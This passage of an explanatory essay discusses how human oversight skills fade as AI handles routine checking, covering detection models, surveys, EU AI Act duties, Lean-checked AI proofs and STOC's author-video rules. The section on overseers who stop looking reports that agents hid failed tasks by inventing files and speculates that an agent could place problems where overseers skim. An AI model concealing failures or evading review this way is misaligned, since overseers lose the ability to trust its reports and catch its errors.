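| Routine work kept as practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
| Staff skill | 5.12 | 2.46 | 0.48 |
| Errors caught while the checker works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Errors caught when it first fails | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| Errors caught ten periods later | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strongest checker stops practising because skill makes so little difference while that checker works. By the formula, raising skill from 0.48 to 5.12 would lift detection from 99.3% to about 99.9%. With the weakest checker, the same improvement would lift it from 53% to 87%. People work more slowly than the AI, so practice reduces output by more than such a small gain justifies. The organisation keeps a little training because it takes fewer resources. That leaves its staff only slightly better than untrained people, who would catch 12.6% of errors alone.

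Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from any workplace. The fall to 21.5% is therefore not a forecast, and a real organisation might see a much smaller fall or none. The result also holds only if the checker substitutes for skill. Some tools produce output that only an expert can interpret, and a better tool of that kind could give an organisation more reason to keep its experts in practice.

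Even in the example, buying the strongest checker is a sensible decision. If the checker is out of action a fifth of the time, an organisation with the strongest checker misses 8.8% of errors overall, compared with 15.0% for one with the weakest. The invented airline figures earlier followed the same pattern, with less skilled pilots but fewer accidents. During outages, though, the organisation with the strongest checker misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0% for the one with the weakest. Outages matter more if errors are also more frequent during them, for example because the same software update disabled the checker and introduced the faults.

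The table assumes that retraining starts at once and helps from the next period. Training usually takes longer than that. Suppose staff need a skill of 1 to catch enough errors, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after the checker fails. If they start at exactly 1, their skill drops to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 while they wait. To have a skill of 1 in the last of those periods, they need to start with

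1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

So an organisation that plans to retrain people when the checker fails needs a reserve of skill 37% above the minimum on the day of the failure. Trainees about to qualify would reduce the reserve needed, as would the practice staff get from checking by hand during the outage. The organisation can also accept more false alarms. When the strongest checker is unavailable, letting staff flag 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6%. If the work can wait, pausing it until the checker returns may be better than either option.

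### Overseers who stop looking

The staff in that model always use whatever skill they have, but Mitchell and colleagues doubt that real overseers do. They cite interviews in which experienced software developers described shortcuts for supervising coding agents, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or makes a mistake that the tests don't cover.

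An agent might also make its failures harder to find. The paper cites research in which agents concealed that they had failed at a task, for instance by making up a file they couldn't obtain. If an agent could predict which steps its overseer skims, it could keep problems out of the steps the overseer reads. The paper raises this only as a possibility, since it is a position paper with no experiment of its own. It has better evidence for the shortcuts than for its claim that supervising AI erodes people's ability to think, which rests partly on the small MIT study of brain connectivity.

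The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Its answer is that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions in quick succession for the user to authorise. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over six months about their problem-solving. Daily use of AI rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. The share who thought they could check the answer to a difficult problem rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%. For complex problems, the hardest category, it rose from 65.0% to 72.7%, then fell to 59.1%.

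This fall is weak evidence. The rounds had 21, 36 and 23 participants, so the drop for difficult problems between the first round and the last is about four people. Some of the participants also changed between rounds. Students made up 43% of the first group and 61% of the last, and they may be less sure of themselves than their lecturers. The researchers ran no statistical tests and had no comparison group without AI.

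The survey's most important limitation is that it did not measure whether people could check an answer. Lower confidence could mean that people had lost the skill, or that six months of catching AI mistakes had taught them how hard checking is. The second would be an improvement. In the last round, only 47.8% of answers to the hardest assigned problem were correct, although 93.8% of the people who rated their answers thought their answers were correct. The two figures may cover different people, because only those who had used ChatGPT were asked for a rating.

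Anthropic heard a similar worry from its own staff in 2025, when it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and held 53 interviews. Most said they could hand over no more than a fifth of their work completely to AI, so they were still supervising the rest. Some feared losing the coding skills they needed for that supervision, a problem the company called a "paradox of supervision". These employees build AI and use it more than almost anyone, so they may notice problems early. But the study recorded their impressions, and nobody tested whether they had become worse at finding errors.

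### What European law asks of overseers

According to Gan and Gan, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires the organisations that deploy these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These articles cover both skill and the power to act. A clerk with no authority to stop the booking agent would not satisfy Article 26, however well she understood the agent. But the Act doesn't specify how an organisation should keep its overseers competent once AI does the routine work, or confirm that they could cope when an automated check is unavailable. A hospital could appoint a doctor who is competent today and have no rule for checking whether she is still competent in five years. Pilots and reactor operators, by contrast,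 have to meet fixed minimums for recent practice.

An organisation can test whether its staff still catch errors by planting mistakes in some of the work it has already verified, then counting how many they find with and without the checker. It also has to count false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones are enough to distinguish a team that catches half of errors from one that catches 90%. That is too few to detect how much a team's ability fades in one period, so an organisation would have to test more cases or repeat the test over a longer time. The test also covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

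Mitchell and colleagues recommend the same test for people who supervise AI agents, and suggest that a missed error should lead to a break, a change of duties or retraining. They also recommend that overseers write down their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and regularly do the underlying task without the AI. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results against staff. People may also resist, since early evidence suggests they like systems less when the design discourages over-reliance.

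### Proofs that a computer has checked

In 2026, mathematicians began to face these problems every week, because AI was producing proofs faster than people could read them. They also have an unusually good automated checker in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof traces every step back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such a proof has so many steps that people generally leave the checking to software.

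Until recently, writing a proof in Lean was slow work for experts. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI now lets mathematicians verify their own papers, and that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can follow his instructions. Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that an internal Anthropic model wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last unfinished item on a list of 100 challenges that people had been working through for 20 years. Buzzard had been writing a Lean version of a more modern proof himself.

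These achievements strongly support the reply that *machines can check machines*. A computer doesn't get tired or start approving steps without reading them. If mathematicians forget how to carry out a long calculation, they can still rely on a proof that Lean has checked.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows why this is useful. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them for errors in less than 24 hours. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error and reports that none of the three papers included Lean code. A little under half of the 722 papers did include it.

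But Lean only checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, not that this is the statement the author meant. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Xena adds that of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, around 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who took "checked in Lean" to mean that it did would have been wrong about these papers.

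Smaller mismatches are harder to see. In Lean's counting numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0, because they don't include negatives. Someone who forgets this can write a formula that looks exactly like the textbook's but means something else, and Lean will accept a correct proof of it. Xena recommends some tests for AI-written code before anyone relies on it, but in November nobody had yet run them systematically on OpenAI's papers.

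*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) separates two tasks that are easy to confuse. If a person has correctly stated a theorem in Lean and an AI finds a proof that Lean accepts, the theorem is true, even if the AI's proof is unrelated to the one in the paper. It is much harder to translate a whole paper, with its definitions and arguments, so that the code means the same as the text. Lean can't confirm that an AI has done this, because it checks only the code.

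Their main example is OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down ("blow up"). They show that the Lean proof and the written proof don't correspond. The result still stands, because Lean checked a proof of it. But a student who learns from the written proof is studying reasoning that Lean didn't check, so the mismatch matters more for passing on knowledge than for the truth of the theorem.

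Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can always resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing. In a technical sense, the problem is harder than the halting problem, which is deciding whether a given program will ever stop. The result covers all possible texts, including very strange ones, so an expert or an AI may still be able to translate most real theorems correctly. But it rules out a perfect automatic translator that would make human confirmation unnecessary.

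### Who confirms the statement

Someone has to check that the statement in the code matches the one in the paper, which is much less work than checking the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. A good school pupil could understand that statement, but the proof relies on large areas of modern number theory. When Lean checks the proof, a person needs far less expertise to be confident that the theorem is true.

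The statements of most theorems are harder to check than Fermat's. To compare the two versions of Lech's conjecture, a reader has to know what the terms mean in this part of algebra and whether the Lean definitions capture them. An AI could compare them and explain any differences, which would catch many mistakes. But someone would then have to decide whether to trust the comparison, and two AI systems that learned from the same texts may share a misunderstanding.

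A mistake in a definition could also outlast the people who made it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's ability to prove theorems and sympathise with the aim of putting all of mathematics into Lean, but they are "deeply concerned" by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They think that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Mathematicians build new Lean proofs on a shared library of earlier ones, so a badly chosen definition could spread into thousands of later results. In niche construction terms, the next generation would inherit it with the rest of the library.

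Outside mathematics, the hardest part of automated checking is often confirming that the statement being proved describes what people want. A computer could correctly prove that a hospital's booking agent always fills every free appointment, yet patients with heart trouble would still wait too long because the rule left out urgency. To write a better rule, someone has to know what the hospital is for and which patients can't wait. Automated checking therefore moves much of the human work from finding errors to deciding what counts as an error, which people usually learn by doing the job.

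### Authors who have to explain their own papers

A paper can be entirely correct and have authors who don't understand it. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, observes that papers made almost entirely by AI and as good as those at major theoretical computer science conferences are becoming more common. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, changed its rules for 2027 as a result. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares about the answer. Such authors couldn't answer basic questions at the conference, where researchers go to learn from one another.

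STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI, but they must disclose any substantial use. All authors must be human, give their names and take full responsibility for the paper. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and every submission is public.

The most unusual rule requires each paper to have a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should cover why the problem matters, the main ideas of the proof, and how the authors overcame the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. The organisers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because of a poor talk alone.

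The rule tests understanding directly, which a written paper no longer does. It may also improve understanding, because authors who have to explain a proof on camera have a reason to study it. In the chatbot trials, people who asked for explanations tended to learn more than those who only took the answer.

The recorded talk is still a fairly weak test. An author could rehearse a script that an AI had written, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask what would happen if an assumption failed. A short live interview would be much harder to fake. Even a good talk doesn't show that the author could have caught an error, because explaining a correct proof is different from noticing a mistake in a faulty one. STOC describes its new rules as experiments, and it is too early to judge how well they work because the conference won't tell authors its decisions until February 2027.

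### Whether a few specialists are enough

Most people have never been able to check an algebra proof or inspect a bridge, and have always relied on the few who can. Society may likewise need only a few well-trained specialists to check AI. If so, it wouldn't matter much if most people lost the skill or never had it.

This is a reasonable reply, and aviation and nuclear power give it some support, because regulators in those fields concentrate on keeping a limited group of people in practice. Specialists may also not need the old routine work to keep their skills. Gan and Gan cite a review of medical education in which simulators with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. They add that someone has to check, for each task, whether such exercises cover the range of cases in real work.

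AI increases the amount of work that needs checking, and the number of specialists has to keep up. STOC's public list showed 1,665 submissions in early November, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years. Authors still had time to send in their videos, so some of those papers may have dropped out since. If all stayed in and each video lasted 25 minutes, watching them all once would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is manageable, but checking a long proof by hand can take far longer.

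People who submit papers can't always help review them. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on its list of reviewers. The organisers think much of the recent growth in submissions across the field comes from papers whose authors aren't qualified to review. Authors who aren't on the list may still be qualified, but even after the organisers rejected a quarter of these papers without a full review, reviewers accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers.

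A small group is also easier to lose. If five people in a country can check a certain kind of AI-designed drug and two retire, their successors will take time to train, and the entry-level jobs that used to produce them are among the first that AI replaces. By Gan and Gan's calculation, the longer new people take to train, the more skill the group must hold in reserve. If the group loses 10% of its skill per period, lengthening training from four periods to ten would raise the reserve from 1.37 to 2.58 times the minimum.

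Specialists also can't check everything AI does. They can examine a model before a company releases it, or review its most important decisions. But when a tenant asks a chatbot about a lease, or an office manager lets an agent reorganise the accounts, only the user is there to check the result.

### Whether judging is easier than doing

Checking a finished sudoku takes a minute, while solving one takes perhaps half an hour. If most work is also easier to check than to do, people could still judge AI's output after losing the ability to produce it themselves. For computers, checking a formal proof in a language such as Lean takes far less ingenuity than finding one, but it is less clear that the same applies to people.

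AI mistakes are easy to catch when they show up in use. The students who built a game with a coding agent could see whether the game worked, but playing it wouldn't reveal a security hole. To find one, a reviewer has to read the code and imagine how someone might attack it, which may be harder than writing the code.

The German survey gives a little evidence that people don't find checking an answer much easier than solving the problem themselves. In the last round, 72.7% of participants thought they could solve a difficult problem on their own, and 68.1% thought they could check whether an answer was correct. Hümmer and colleagues found a similar gap for complex problems, 63.6% against 59.1%. Each gap is only one person, and in the second round more people felt able to check than to solve. Still, if checking were far easier, many more people should have felt able to check than to solve every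 time.

In the studies so far, nearly everyone who was good at judging a kind of work had first learned to do it. The Kraków doctors who trained with AI came closest to an exception, because judging its alerts was part of their training, but they also did hundreds of supervised colonoscopies.

An experiment could test whether people need to write programs to learn to check them. Researchers would randomly assign beginners to spend a year either writing programs or only reviewing AI-written ones, with the same teachers and number of hours. Both groups would then review new programs with planted errors, some that show up when the program runs and some that don't. If the reviewers caught as many hidden errors as the writers, schools could stop teaching much of what AI now does and still produce people who can check its work.
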